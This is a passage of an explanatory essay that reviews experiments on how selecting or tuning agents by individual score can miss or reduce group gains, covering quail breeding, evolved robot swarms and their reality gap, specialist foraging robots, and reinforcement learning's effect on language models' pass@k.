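The quail experiment in the 2013 paper is a cleaner test, because Muir and colleagues changed only which birds shared a cage. They bred Japanese quail for weight at 43 days, in cages of 16. Quail fight and sometimes eat each other, and a bird that died before weighing counted as zero. In one line, all 16 birds in a cage had the same father, while in the other each had a different father. In both lines, the team used the same statistical method to estimate each bird's genetic merit from its own and its relatives' weights, and bred from the highest-ranked birds.

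A new group of quail hatched every three weeks, which is about a fifth of a generation. Weight rose by 1.30 ± 0.31 grams per hatch in the line caged with relatives and by 0.13 ± 0.40 grams in the line caged with strangers. In the later hatches, 6.6% of the birds caged with relatives died, compared with 8.5% of those caged with strangers.

The team had also estimated the quantities in the formula for the original population: var(D) was 24.6, cov(D, S) was −1.2 and var(S) was 1.04. With 15 cagemates, selecting birds among strangers gives

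24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6

The result is positive but small, because competition cancels nearly three quarters of the direct gain. With 22 birds to a cage instead of 16, it would have been negative. For a bird caged with its own copies, the corresponding figure is

var(T) = 24.6 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04 = 222.6

Half-siblings fall in between. If cagemates share a fraction r of the inherited differences, the result is (1 − r) times the first figure plus r times the second. For half-siblings r is a quarter, which gives about 61, or nine times the figure for strangers. The full prediction, which also accounted for how much a bird's relatives counted in the ranking, was 1.8 grams per hatch with relatives and 0.1 with strangers. Neither measured result differed significantly from its predicted value.

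By the definitions used here, the birds caged with strangers had a missed gain rather than a decline. Their weight did not fall, but the same number of birds and the same effort could have produced ten times the progress. This is the best-controlled of the animal results. A developer who looked only for a falling group score would have found nothing wrong.

Breeders can combine individual and group selection. They can rank each bird by its own score plus a fraction g of the summed scores of its cagemates, where g = 0 is individual selection and g = 1 is group selection. Muir and colleagues calculated that when cagemates are at least half-siblings, g = 0.2 gives nearly the full benefit of group selection. Among unrelated birds, g has to be about 0.8.

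Animals selected among relatives can still do badly among outsiders. In the interview with Prosocial World, Muir recalls that Newsham Hybrids, a pig-breeding company, rapidly improved its animals' welfare through group selection. The company's new owners got rid of the pigs, calling them "a bunch of pacifists" that lost every fight when farmers mixed them with ordinary pigs. The guarantee that var(T) is never negative holds for an agent that will live among its own kind.

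### Identical and mixed teams of foraging robots

Hens in a cage are never copies of one another, but robots in a swarm usually are. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested whether that matters. They simulated teams of ten small wheeled robots that had to push tokens to one wall of a square arena 50 centimetres wide. The ten robots in a team had either the same controller or ten different ones, and the evolutionary algorithm picked parents either by individual score or by team score. That gives four combinations, which the team tried on three tasks:

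- Small tokens only. The arena held six tokens that one robot could push alone, each worth one point to the robot that delivered it.
- Large tokens only. The arena held four tokens that took at least two robots to move. Each was worth one point to all ten members of the team, whether they had helped or not.
- Both. The arena held six small and four large tokens, with the same points as before.

For each combination and task, the researchers ran 20 independent evolutions of 300 generations, with 100 teams in every generation. They then tested the best team from each run 1,000 times.

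| | Small tokens | Large tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical robots, individual selection | Middle | Best | Best |
| Identical robots, team selection | Middle | Best | Best |
| Mixed robots, individual selection | Best | Lower | Lower |
| Mixed robots, team selection | Worst | Lower | Lower |

Teams of identical robots did equally well under individual and team selection in every task. This is because, as in the formula, when all ten robots have the same controller, any harm it does to teammates lowers its own score. The algorithm also picked parents with a probability proportional to their scores, so the ten copies' combined chance of being picked equalled the team's chance. To check whether the result depended on this rule, Waibel and colleagues kept only the top 30% instead, and again found no significant difference in any task.

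Mixed teams under individual selection did best on the small tokens, which a robot could collect without help. Each mixed team tested ten controllers at once, while a team of identical robots tested only one, so the mixed population searched ten times as many. The advantage disappeared when the researchers equalized the number of controllers and the amount of testing each one got. The robots competed for the six tokens, but in a team that already collects all six, a faster robot only takes tokens that a teammate would have delivered. The total therefore stays the same, as at the break-even point of the formula.

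Mixed teams selected by team score did worst on this task because the algorithm could not separate each controller's contribution from the team's result. It therefore kept poor controllers that were in good teams and discarded good ones that were in poor teams. Selecting by the group's score is not enough on its own, but it works well when the robots in a team are copies, because there is only one controller to credit.

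On the large tokens, identical teams scored up to 70% higher than mixed ones, partly because all members of a mixed team got the same score. But the gap remained when the researchers gave five points to each of the two carriers instead of one point to every robot, and evened out the search as before. They suggest that a robot in a mixed team has a harder problem because it must learn to work with nine different partners, which change every generation.

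When the arena held both kinds of token, the mixed robots under individual selection mostly collected the small ones and left the large ones alone. As a rough calculation, if two robots carry a large token and each is credited with half of it, each earns half a point and the team earns five. A small token earns the robot one point and the team one. Individual selection among unrelated robots therefore favours the small token, although it is worth a fifth as much to the team.

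The researchers then made the group's score fall during a run by changing the reward. For 300 generations, they gave five points to each robot carrying a large token, and the mixed robots learned to collect mainly large ones. From generation 300, they gave one point to each member of the team instead. By generation 500, the robots were collecting mainly small tokens and the team score had dropped significantly.

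This doesn't count as a decline, because the team score was the sum of the individual scores, so the average robot did worse too. Selection kept favouring robots that did better than their teammates, even as all the robots' scores fell. The scores fell because the reward changed, not because of prolonged tuning on the same reward. In teams of robots with identical controllers, the individual disadvantage of collecting large tokens made no difference to what the robots collected, because no robot could gain an advantage over its teammates.

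Individual selection can evidently produce good cooperation, since it did so in both tasks with large tokens when the teammates were identical. Cooperation depended on whether a controller's score included its effect on the other robots. The researchers scored every robot in a team, but developers who tune an agent alone and then copy it get no feedback on how the copies affect one another. A robot tested alone could not have moved a large token, so every controller would have scored zero on that task and selection could not have favored any of them. In the arena with both kinds of token, solo testing could have rewarded only the collection of small ones. The group would probably just miss the gain from moving large tokens, although a robot chasing small tokens might also get in the way of others.

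Waibel and colleagues left out tasks that reward specialisation, where different robots do different jobs. Mixed teams might do better on such tasks for reasons unrelated to how many controllers they try.

### Rewards that count the effect on others

A designer who can't test agents among their own copies can instead change the reward. The simplest change is to give every agent the group's score as its reward. But in a large group, one agent's behaviour barely affects that score, so the agent learns little about what it did right. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025), in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, cite David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer for the argument that shared rewards don't scale to larger groups and that individual rewards solve this problem.

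The individual reward associated with Wolpert and Tumer's work is the difference reward. An agent receives the group's score minus the score that the group would have had without it:

reward of agent i = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

In the overfishing example, the difference reward changes sign at the point where further fishing starts to do harm. When twenty boats caught 6 tonnes each, the group result was minus 120. A boat judged by its own catch would score 6, but without it the other nineteen would have caught 114 tonnes and had a result of minus 114, so its difference reward was minus 6. When the boats caught only 4 tonnes each and stayed below the threshold, each boat's difference reward was plus 4, the same as its catch.

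In the additive model, an agent's difference reward equals its T plus a term that depends only on its groupmates. Among unrelated partners, that term varies by chance, so selecting on the difference reward changes the group in the direction of var(T). This gives unrelated agents the protection that copies have without it. However, calculating the difference reward requires working out how the group would have done without each agent. If each calculation takes a fresh simulation, a group of 1,024 needs 1,025 runs instead of one.

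A less demanding method is to blend the two scores, much as breeders do with g. Schossau and colleagues mention the system OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2, which had a setting called "team spirit" for the balance between individual skill and team play. The developers changed this setting during training. Schossau's team objects that someone has to find the right schedule for each new problem.

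Their own proposal, which has no such setting, gives every agent the score of the worst performer in its group. If four agents collect 10, 10, 10 and 2 pieces of food, they average 8 but each scores 2. If they collect 7 each, they average 7 and each scores 7. The proposal therefore favours the second group, whereas a reward based on the average would favour the first.

To test this, Schossau and colleagues placed four simulated agents in a room of 16 by 16 tiles filled with food. The agents could eat, move, beep to one another and hand over food. The researchers evolved them for 50,000 generations in 40 separate runs, rewarding all four with the group's average, minimum or maximum score. Each group was either four copies of one agent or four agents drawn at random from the population.

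Groups of copies rewarded by the average or the minimum collected the most food, with no significant difference between the two, but the minimum produced a much more even split. Under the maximum, one agent typically ended up with most of the food. The ranking was similar when the researchers trained agents by a simple form of reinforcement learning, where one program controlling all four agents did better than four separate programs. In a second task, crossing an intersection, the minimum also gave a more even outcome and better group performance.

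The weakest-member reward made foraging fairer without measurably reducing the total food collected. According to the abstract, agents trained this way also outperform "purely selfish" ones. The foraging experiment did not make that comparison, because all three rewards were based on group performance, never on an agent's own food alone.

The method may also be hard to use in large groups. With four agents, the lowest score gives the algorithm some information about each of them. In the group of 1,024 scent-followers, many agents collected nothing even when the group score was at its highest, so the weakest-member reward would have been zero. An algorithm using that reward could not have distinguished this group from one in which no agent collected anything.

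## Robot swarms tuned too long in simulation

Testing a controller among its own copies protects the team only if the test resembles the conditions in which the robots will work, and the test is usually run in a simulator. Francesca and Birattari (2016) found in their review, *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, that most notable studies of evolved swarms scored the swarm as a whole. Many of those studies never tested the evolved controllers on real robots, or did so only as a demonstration.

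The difference between a simulator and the world it imitates is called the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes it as many smaller gaps, one for each physical mechanism the simulator gets wrong. In a swarm, according to *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026), small errors in sensing, timing or movement can also spread from robot to robot and change how the whole group behaves, even when every robot runs its program correctly.

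Swarms therefore often do worse in reality than in simulation. This gap alone doesn't show that tuning is harmful, since a swarm could score a third lower in reality than in simulation and still improve with every round of tuning. To find out whether longer tuning makes real swarms worse, researchers have to save controllers at several stages of tuning and test them all on robots.

### Thirty evolutionary runs and 120 trials on real robots

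Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016), in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, did this with 20 e-pucks, which are two-wheeled robots about 7 centimetres across. The robots started at random positions in a walled arena of 4.91 square metres. The floor was grey except for two black circles, a and b, each with a radius of 35 centimetres. The robots had 240 seconds to gather on either circle, and the swarm's score was

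F = max(Na, Nb) / N

where Na and Nb are the numbers of robots on the two circles at the end and N is 20. If 12 robots are on one circle, 5 on the other and 3 elsewhere, the score is 12/20, or 0.6. Ten on each circle would score only 0.5, so the robots have to settle on the same circle without a leader.

Each robot's neural network connected 24 sensor inputs directly to the two wheels. The inputs covered obstacles, light, floor colour and other robots within 70 centimetres. A constant input brought the total to 25, so the network had 25 × 2 = 50 weights to tune. In each iteration, the evolutionary algorithm tested 100 networks ten times each in simulation, kept the best 20 unchanged and replaced the other 80 with mutated copies of those 20.

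The team ran the algorithm 30 times for 256 iterations and saved the best network at iterations 4, 16, 64 and 256. They tested each of these 120 networks once in simulation and once on the real swarm. An overhead tracking system scored the real trials and drove the robots to new random positions between them. The real trials took eight hours of running time.

Between iterations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell in reality. Both changes were significant at the 95% level in a paired Wilcoxon test. This test ranks the 30 runs by the size of their change in score, then checks whether the rises outweigh the falls, or the reverse, by more than chance would explain.

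Thirty independent runs and a significance test make this better evidence of a fall than the one representative curve for the scent-following agents. But Birattari and colleagues plot the averages without stating the size of the fall, and four checkpoints are too few to locate the peak precisely. They had predicted that the two curves would diverge, but not at which iteration. If they chose to test the last interval after seeing the curves, the chance of a false positive was up to about 15% rather than 5%.

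The researchers call their results preliminary because they tested one design method on one task. They say they have no reason to doubt that the same thing could happen with other methods or with single robots.

### Overdesign and early stopping

Birattari and colleagues named the effect "overdesign", by analogy with overfitting in machine learning. A network trained on a fixed set of examples first learns general patterns. With further training, it increasingly fits the quirks of those examples, so its error on new examples starts to grow even as its error on the training examples keeps shrinking. In overdesign, the simulator corresponds to the training examples and reality to the new ones.

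Birattari had seen a similar effect in work without robots. He tuned a search algorithm on one instance of a standard optimisation problem and tested it on another. As tuning continued, the solutions kept improving on the first instance but eventually got worse on the second.

A common remedy for overfitting is early stopping. The developer sets some examples aside, tests the network on them at intervals during training, and stops when the error on them begins to rise. For the e-pucks, this would have meant keeping the networks from iteration 64, which took a quarter of the computation. But the developer would have to test the networks on real robots instead of set-aside examples, and designers use simulators largely to avoid such trials.

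### Why scoring the group did not prevent it

The algorithm tuned the e-pucks on their group score, with 20 copies in the arena each time, an approach the hen and foraging experiments support. The robots had no individual score, so this isn't a decline in the strict sense. The swarm got worse during tuning because the simulated group score had stopped tracking the real one.

The covariance formula for selection covers this case too. Let T_sim be what a controller contributes to the group in simulation and T_real what it contributes in reality. Selecting on the simulated score changes the real group in the direction of

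cov(T_real, T_sim)

If the simulator were perfect, the covariance between simulated and real scores would be a variance and could never be negative, but with an imperfect simulator it can have either sign. Early in tuning, controllers probably differ mainly in basic skills, such as stopping on black floor, that help both in simulation and in reality, so the covariance is positive. Once nearly all the candidates have those skills, the remaining differences may lie in how well each controller exploits quirks of the simulator, and the covariance can become negative. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, with the simulated group score used as a proxy for the real one.

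Group scoring therefore can't correct for differences between the test and the place of use, which is the problem early stopping addresses. A designer who tunes one robot alone in a simulator and then deploys a real swarm of copies faces that problem and also the risk that the copies may harm one another. If the swarm performed worse, the drop alone wouldn't show which was the cause.

### Neural networks compared with ready-made modules

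If overdesign is a kind of overfitting, more flexible controllers should suffer more from the reality gap, because they can adapt to more of the simulator's quirks. The Brussels group tested this with AutoMoDe, a deliberately inflexible modular method. It assembles a controller from six ready-made behaviours, such as "move towards the light", and six conditions for switching between them, such as "the floor is black". The algorithm chooses and adjusts the modules but can't invent new ones.

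*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared an early version of this method with EvoStick, the neural method that Birattari's team later used. Five researchers each devised a task for 20 e-pucks without knowing which modules the first method contained. Each method had 200,000 simulated trials per task.

| Task | Better method on the real robots |
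|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with walls on three sides | Modular |
| Cover as much ground as possible while staying connected | Neural |
| Spread out while avoiding black areas | About equal |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | Modular |
| Gather on a black area, with a light as a cue | Modular |

The same researchers also designed controllers by hand, with four hours for each and only simulation for testing. When they could program the robots however they liked, their swarms also performed worse in reality than in simulation, and did significantly worse than the modular method over the five tasks. Their swarms beat every other method when the researchers had to use that method's modules. Only one person worked on each task in each condition, so this is weak evidence about human designers, but it suggests that the gap between simulation and reality isn't unique to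 evolution.

The two automatic methods also used different search algorithms, which could have explained the results. Francesca (2017) checked this by tuning the neural network with the modular method's algorithm. On two tasks, the resulting network never did better than EvoStick, so the modular method's advantage probably comes from the controllers.

EvoStick is a simple algorithm, and a more sophisticated one might have performed better. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) compared nine neural methods with Chocolate, a newer modular method, and with robots that wandered at random. Two of the nine were based on CMA-ES, the algorithm that tuned the scent-following agents. Each method produced ten controllers for each of five tasks, again for 20 e-pucks.

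In simulation, every neural method clearly beat the random walk, and some did better than Chocolate on some tasks. On real robots, the neural methods did only marginally better than the random walk and significantly worse than Chocolate. The differences among the neural methods also disappeared, so the more sophisticated ones had no advantage over the simpler ones.

The robots' movements suggest why. Simulated robots slid past one another and along the walls, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. The simulated robots were also identical, but the real ones' sensors and motors varied slightly, which disrupted the orderly circling that some controllers relied on. Both problems got worse where robots crowded together, so testing a real robot alone would probably have missed much of this.

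The comparisons from 2014 and 2021 found a large gap at the end of tuning, but neither tracked real-world performance during tuning, so they don't replicate the overdesign result. They may also overstate the weakness of neural networks, because stopping earlier might have narrowed Chocolate's lead. In Birattari's experiment, each iteration took 1,000 simulated trials. At that rate, 200,000 trials come to 200 iterations, well past the checkpoint at iteration 64, after which the e-pucks got worse.

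### Would a better simulator solve the problem?

Hasselmann and colleagues argue against blaming the simulator instead of the tuning, because the random walk scored about the same in simulation and reality. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a robot that only drives straight and turns at obstacles barely depends on most of the sensors the simulator has to model. Chocolate's controllers do use those sensors, so their smaller drop in performance from the same simulator to reality is more persuasive.

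Ligot and Birattari (2022) ran a more direct test in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*. They designed controllers for two tasks in both the usual simulation model and a second model that predicted real scores better. In reality, neural controllers designed in the usual model lost 81% of their simulated score, and those designed in the more accurate model lost 86%. Modular controllers lost 29% and 25%, respectively. The more accurate model made no clear difference to either method, as one would expect if controllers overfit whichever simulator produces them.

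Reinforcement learning can have the same problem. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) trained robot controllers on several computer models of how guppies behave. Each controller learned strategies that were specific to its model and did not transfer to the others.

Kuckling doubts that more realistic simulation alone can close the gap with reality for swarms, since no simulation is identical to the real system and detailed simulations of thousands of robots would take too much computing power. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) uses a simple simulator that needs less computing power. The researchers measure the real robots, put the measurements into the simulator and compare it with the robots. When the two differ, they change whichever is less expensive to change, which is sometimes the robot.

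Some swarms do transfer well to reality. Francesca and Birattari describe ten aquatic robots with evolved controllers that worked on open water near Lisbon. The robots shared an area of 330 by 190 metres, so crowding may have mattered less than among e-pucks, which had a quarter of a square metre each. A mismatch between simulator and reality can even help. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), a safety layer that was missing from the simulator made real robots slow down and turn away from one another sooner, and on one task they did better in reality than in simulation.

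### Early stopping without real robots

A second simulator might also show when to stop tuning, without tests on real robots. Ligot and Birattari propose that the designer tune in one simulator, test checkpoints in another, and stop when the second score begins to fall. Their data give some idea of how well this might work. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 45 tasks, together with their scores on real e-puck robots. For every pair from the same study, they checked whether the controller that scored higher in simulation also did better in reality.

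The model used for tuning was correct in 47% of pairs, no better than a coin toss, and the second model was correct in 54%. Most controllers had only one real trial, so chance decided some of the comparisons and even an ideal predictor would have made mistakes.

The second model was most useful for comparing different kinds of controller, such as a neural one with a modular one. It was right 67% of the time in those comparisons, against 51% for the tuning model. When both controllers were of the same kind, it was right in only 46% of pairs, against 45% for the tuning model. Early stopping depends on comparing controllers of the same kind, because it chooses among checkpoints of one network. On this evidence, a designer who wants to know when to stop still needs to test some checkpoints on real robots.

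## Specialist and generalist foraging robots

The foraging robots that Waibel and colleagues evolved all did the same job. In many groups, members do different jobs, and a designer can tune each one on its own job. A specialist may then score well on its job without helping the group, because the group also depends on the other jobs.

### When dividing the work pays

Leafcutter ants that harvest trees often split the work. "Droppers" cut leaves in the crown and let them fall, and "collectors" carry them to the nest from the pile on the ground, called the cache. An ant that does the whole job is a generalist. Splitting the work saves climbing, but collectors have to find the fallen leaves, and some leaves get lost. In *Evolution of self-organised division of labour driven by stigmergy in leaf-cutter ants*, Di Pietro, Govoni and colleagues (2022) simulated colonies of 25 foragers. Generalists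 did better on flat ground, the two strategies were about equal on a medium-sized tree, and splitting the work did better on a tall one.

Roboticists have turned this into a test task, with objects at the top of a slope, a cache at the bottom and a target area beyond it. *The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems* (Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues, 2026) simulates robots that drive at up to 1 metre per second on the flat, 0.2 uphill and 1.5 downhill. A generalist needs at least 15 seconds to climb the 3-metre slope, 2 to come down and 2 to cross the cache both ways, so it can make only about three round trips in a 60-second trial. Once a dropper is at the top and a collector is at the bottom, neither has to climb again.

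Specialising can also help when generalists would get in each other's way. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, estimate how much faster a job goes when a second generalist joins the first. For two agents, their formula comes to

speed-up = 1 / Σ [f(i) / s(i)]

where f(i) is the share of the time that part i takes, and s(i) is 2 if two agents can do that part at once and 1 if they can't. If half of a cooking job needs the only stove, the speed-up is 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33. A second generalist then adds only a third, so the two agents may do better by taking different parts.

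Specialisation also has drawbacks. Mieczkowski's team trained pairs of agents on a shared reward in a cooking game. In more complex kitchens, the agents tended to specialise even where generalists should have been faster. *Too Many Specialists* (Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulated kitchen, where some cooks refused any task outside their speciality. When all the cooks did so, they served significantly fewer meals, because cooks stood idle while other tasks needed doing.

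### Evolving a division of labour with a group score

Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, first tested every mix of hand-written dropper, collector and generalist programs in simulated teams of four. On a slope that cut the robots' speed to a tenth, two droppers and two collectors retrieved the most objects, 144 in 5,000 seconds. Four generalists did best on a flat floor, with 120.

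An evolutionary algorithm then built controllers from simpler behaviours instead of the ready-made roles. A robot could drive towards a light, drive away from it, wander, pick up an object or drop one. All four robots in a team had the same controller, and the algorithm selected only on the number of objects the team brought home. In 13 of 22 runs, the final controllers divided the work for most of the objects. No run that reached a high degree of division went back to generalist foraging within the 2,000 generations. Some of the other runs got stuck on generalist foraging, which was worse on the slope. The best evolved team brought home 135 objects, not significantly fewer than the best hand-written mix.

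These robots could do different jobs with the same controller because they met different situations. Under a typical controller, a robot that found objects in the cache took them home, and one that found none drove up to the source. More robots therefore worked as collectors when the cache held many objects, and more worked as droppers when it held few. The robots also divided the work in a larger group. When the researchers put one of the controllers into 20 robots and enlarged the arena to match, the total rose from 103 objects to 457, about 4.4 times as many.

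An algorithm can also evolve two different controllers using one group score. In *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms* (van Diggelen, De Carlo and colleagues, 2024), 20 simulated robots had to find the brightest spot, at the centre of an arena, much as in van Diggelen's 2022 study. Ten robots had one neural network and ten had another, and CMA-ES tuned both networks together on the group score. One half of the swarm evolved to move in closer alignment, while the other half did better near the centre.

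From the starting distance used in training, the mixed swarm scored 0.43 out of 1, while swarms of only one type scored 0.33 and 0.38. This comparison favours the mixed swarm because both networks had evolved in mixed swarms. The team also evolved a swarm of identical robots from the start, which is a fairer comparison. That swarm reached about the same top score in training and averaged 0.37 over six test conditions, compared with 0.40 for the mixed swarm. The gain from having two types was therefore small on this task.

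### Why specialisation can fail to evolve

Specialists are harder to evolve when each robot's own success determines which controllers survive. Montanier, Carrignon and Bredeche (2016), in *Behavioral specialization in embodied evolutionary robotics*, simulated 200 robots that evolved while they worked, without a central algorithm. Each robot sent its controller's parameters to nearby robots. After 600 time steps, it replaced its own controller with a slightly altered copy of one it had received.

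The arena held two kinds of food, and each could feed half the population. One parameter determined which kind a robot could use, so the whole population could survive only if it split into two groups. The researchers varied how strongly a robot's choice of its next controller depended on the score of the robot that sent it. Bredeche, Montanier and Carrignon (2017), in *Benefits of Proportionate Selection in Embodied Evolution*, later added a gentler rule, under which higher scores only raised the chance of being chosen. With the two foods in separate places, 50 runs under each rule ended as follows:

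| How a robot chose its next controller | Two groups | One group | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 18 | 32 | 0 |
| Best of 5 drawn at random | 8 | 37 | 5 |
| Best of 20 drawn at random | 3 | 35 | 12 |
| Always the best received | 1 | 31 | 18 |
| In proportion to score | 28 | 22 | 0 |

Among the first four rules, stronger selection for individual success made the population less likely to split into two groups and more likely to die out. Montanier and colleagues suggest that strong selection leaves too little room to explore other ways of surviving. The damage came from copying only the top scorers rather than from scoring individuals, since the gentler rule also used individual scores and did better than random choice. In populations of 500, the gentler rule produced two groups in 49 of 50 runs, compared with 11 when robots always chose the best.

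This isn't a decline as defined here, because the experiments compared selection rules rather than stages of tuning, and the individual robots also did badly when their population died out.

Mixing also made it harder for two groups to form. When both foods were in the same place, robots of both types exchanged parameters freely, so one type could easily replace the other. No rule produced two groups in more than 4 of 50 such runs with 200 robots. In a simplified model, Montanier and colleagues limited the number of partners each agent could exchange parameters with. When each agent had very few partners, the population specialised even under strong selection.

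### Specialists evolved separately

A designer can avoid this problem by fixing the roles in advance and evolving a controller for each. Leopardi's team first tried this on a small scale with the slope task. They evolved neural networks as generalists, droppers and collectors for 100 generations, with one robot in the arena and three runs per role. Then they tested the finished controllers in pairs over ten trials.

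Each specialist did its own subtask well, but pairs of generalists beat pairs of specialists. The individual scores were also a poor guide to which specialists would work well together. Collectors C2 and C3 had equally high scores on their subtask, but when paired with the top-scoring dropper, D2, C2 made the best specialist team and C3 made the worst. With ten trials, chance may account for part of the difference between these two teams.

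One reason for the specialists' poor results is that collectors can deliver only the objects that droppers put in the cache. In a hypothetical trial, suppose a dropper working alone puts 10 objects into the cache, and a collector working alone from a full cache delivers 12. Together they can deliver at most 10. Tuning the collector to deliver 15 would raise its individual score but not the team's.

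Losses at the two stages also multiply. If the dropper manages only 80% of its usual number when another robot is present, and the collector delivers 70% of those, the team delivers

10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6 objects

Two generalists that deliver 3 objects each would do better. They also depend less on each other. If one generalist gets stuck, the other still delivers 3, but if either specialist gets stuck, deliveries soon stop.

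Handing objects over also adds work, because a pair of specialists has to find and grasp each object twice, with a chance of failure each time, while a generalist does so only once. Each specialist had also evolved alone, so during training it had never had to avoid another robot or depend on one for its supply of objects. This might explain why C2 and C3 performed so differently with the same dropper. Two collectors can be equally good in the training arena but differ in how well they cope with objects that arrive late or land in unexpected places.

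The experiment was too small to settle whether specialisation is worthwhile, with only three runs per role and teams of two robots, the smallest possible size. A hundred generations may also have been too few. Because the experiment never evolved specialists together as a team, it can't separate the harm caused by dividing the work from the harm caused by tuning the two roles separately.

### What changed with more tuning

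Leopardi and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these limits, with five runs per role, teams of two to eight robots and up to 5,000 generations. The robots pushed objects instead of grasping them. Generalists evolved in full teams, while droppers and collectors evolved separately in teams half that size. Each specialist role got half as many generations as the generalists, so both approaches used the same total.

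The table gives the average best scores, in objects per 60 seconds, at the end of evolution. The last column shows the largest total number of generations at which generalists still matched or beat specialists in full-team tests.

| Team size | Generalists, full team | Droppers, half team | Collectors, half team | Generalists level or ahead up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 23.4 | 29.2 | 1,000 |
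| 4 | 14.0 | 35.6 | 50.2 | 300 |
| 6 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 63.2 | 100 |
| 8 | 26.0 | 52.8 | 78.0 | 30 |

With enough tuning, the specialists overtook the generalists at every team size, and larger teams needed less tuning. The earlier experiment, which the generalists won, used two robots and 100 generations. In this experiment, the generalists were still level or ahead at 1,000 generations. The two set-ups differ, but the earlier result is what one would expect from so little tuning.

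The scores suggest why the specialists had so much room to improve. In a team of two, the dropper's 23.4 objects roughly capped the specialists' total, and the generalists managed 8.4. The specialists could fall 64% short of that cap and still match the generalists. The droppers handled fewer objects than the collectors at every team size, so an equal split may not have been best. In the team of eight, three collectors could handle 63.2 objects, more than four droppers supplied, so moving one robot from collecting to dropping might have raised the total.

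In teams of two robots, the specialists' lead first became statistically significant at 2,500 generations, but at some larger numbers of generations it was not significant. In teams of eight, it was significant from 60 generations onwards. All these results come from simulation, so they don't show how much of the lead would remain with real robots.

Neither experiment shows a decline in group score. The first tested only finished controllers, so it had no earlier score to compare them with. In the second, specialist teams were at first level with or behind generalist teams, then overtook them as tuning continued. The generalists were also improving or had levelled off, so the specialists' group score must have risen, even though no dropper had ever trained with a collector.

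The first experiment is better described as a missed gain, because the same small amount of tuning could have produced a better team of generalists. Strictly, though, showing a missed gain requires a comparison with agents tuned as a group, and those generalists had also evolved alone. A direct test would be to evolve droppers and collectors together, selecting each pair by the number of objects it delivered.

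Results from the larger teams hint at what group tuning might produce. Three of the generalist controllers that Leopardi and colleagues evolved in teams of eight divided the work without being rewarded for it. Robots that started near the source became droppers, and those that started near the cache or target became collectors. Ferrante's team had expected neural networks to need some form of memory to divide work this way, but these networks had none.

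## Reasoning models trained to be right on the first try

Unlike droppers and collectors, which depend on each other's work, language-model agents can work as a group without any contact. A user gives the same problem to several copies of one model, each copy works alone, and the group succeeds if any copy finds the answer. This suits tasks where a program can check the answers, such as code with tests, because someone still has to pick out the right one. Tuning can make even this group worse by making the copies fail on the same problems more often.

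### Pass@1 and pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over its problems. Pass@1 is the individual score, and pass@k is the score of a group of k copies.

Researchers can't observe p, and drawing only k attempts per problem gives a noisy result. They usually draw a larger number n and count the correct ones, c. They then work out how often a random k of the n attempts would include a correct one:

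pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If exactly one of 256 attempts is correct, a random sample of 64 includes it a quarter of the time, so the estimate of pass@64 is 0.25. Putting p = 1/256 into the first formula would give 0.22, and this shortcut underestimates pass@64 on average.

In an invented example, model A solves each problem with probability 0.2. Model B solves half the problems with probability 0.9 each and never solves the rest.

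| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

Tuning that turned A into B would more than double the individual score but halve the score of a group of 32. Nearly all of B's errors fall on the same half of the problems, where adding more copies doesn't help.

### When the untuned model overtakes

Developers train many reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several attempts at each training problem, often eight, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is pass@1 on the training problems, so RLVR directly tunes the individual score.

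Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion on six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to competition problems. They also tested two coding models and one that answers questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untuned models caught up as the number of attempts grew to the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the untuned 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one with 128 attempts.

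The crossover point depends on the benchmark. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. The untuned model overtook the trained one between 4 and 8 attempts on MATH-500, and between 8 and 16 on AIME 2025, a harder benchmark taken from a competition for American school pupils.

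Yue's team also listed which of the 30 AIME 2024 problems each model could solve. The untuned 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once. The trained one solved 19, all among those 23. On a stretch of coding problems, the trained model failed on four that the untuned model solved, and solved one that the untuned model didn't. A model could occasionally guess an AIME answer, which is a whole number below 1,000, but it is very unlikely to pass a full set of code tests by luck.

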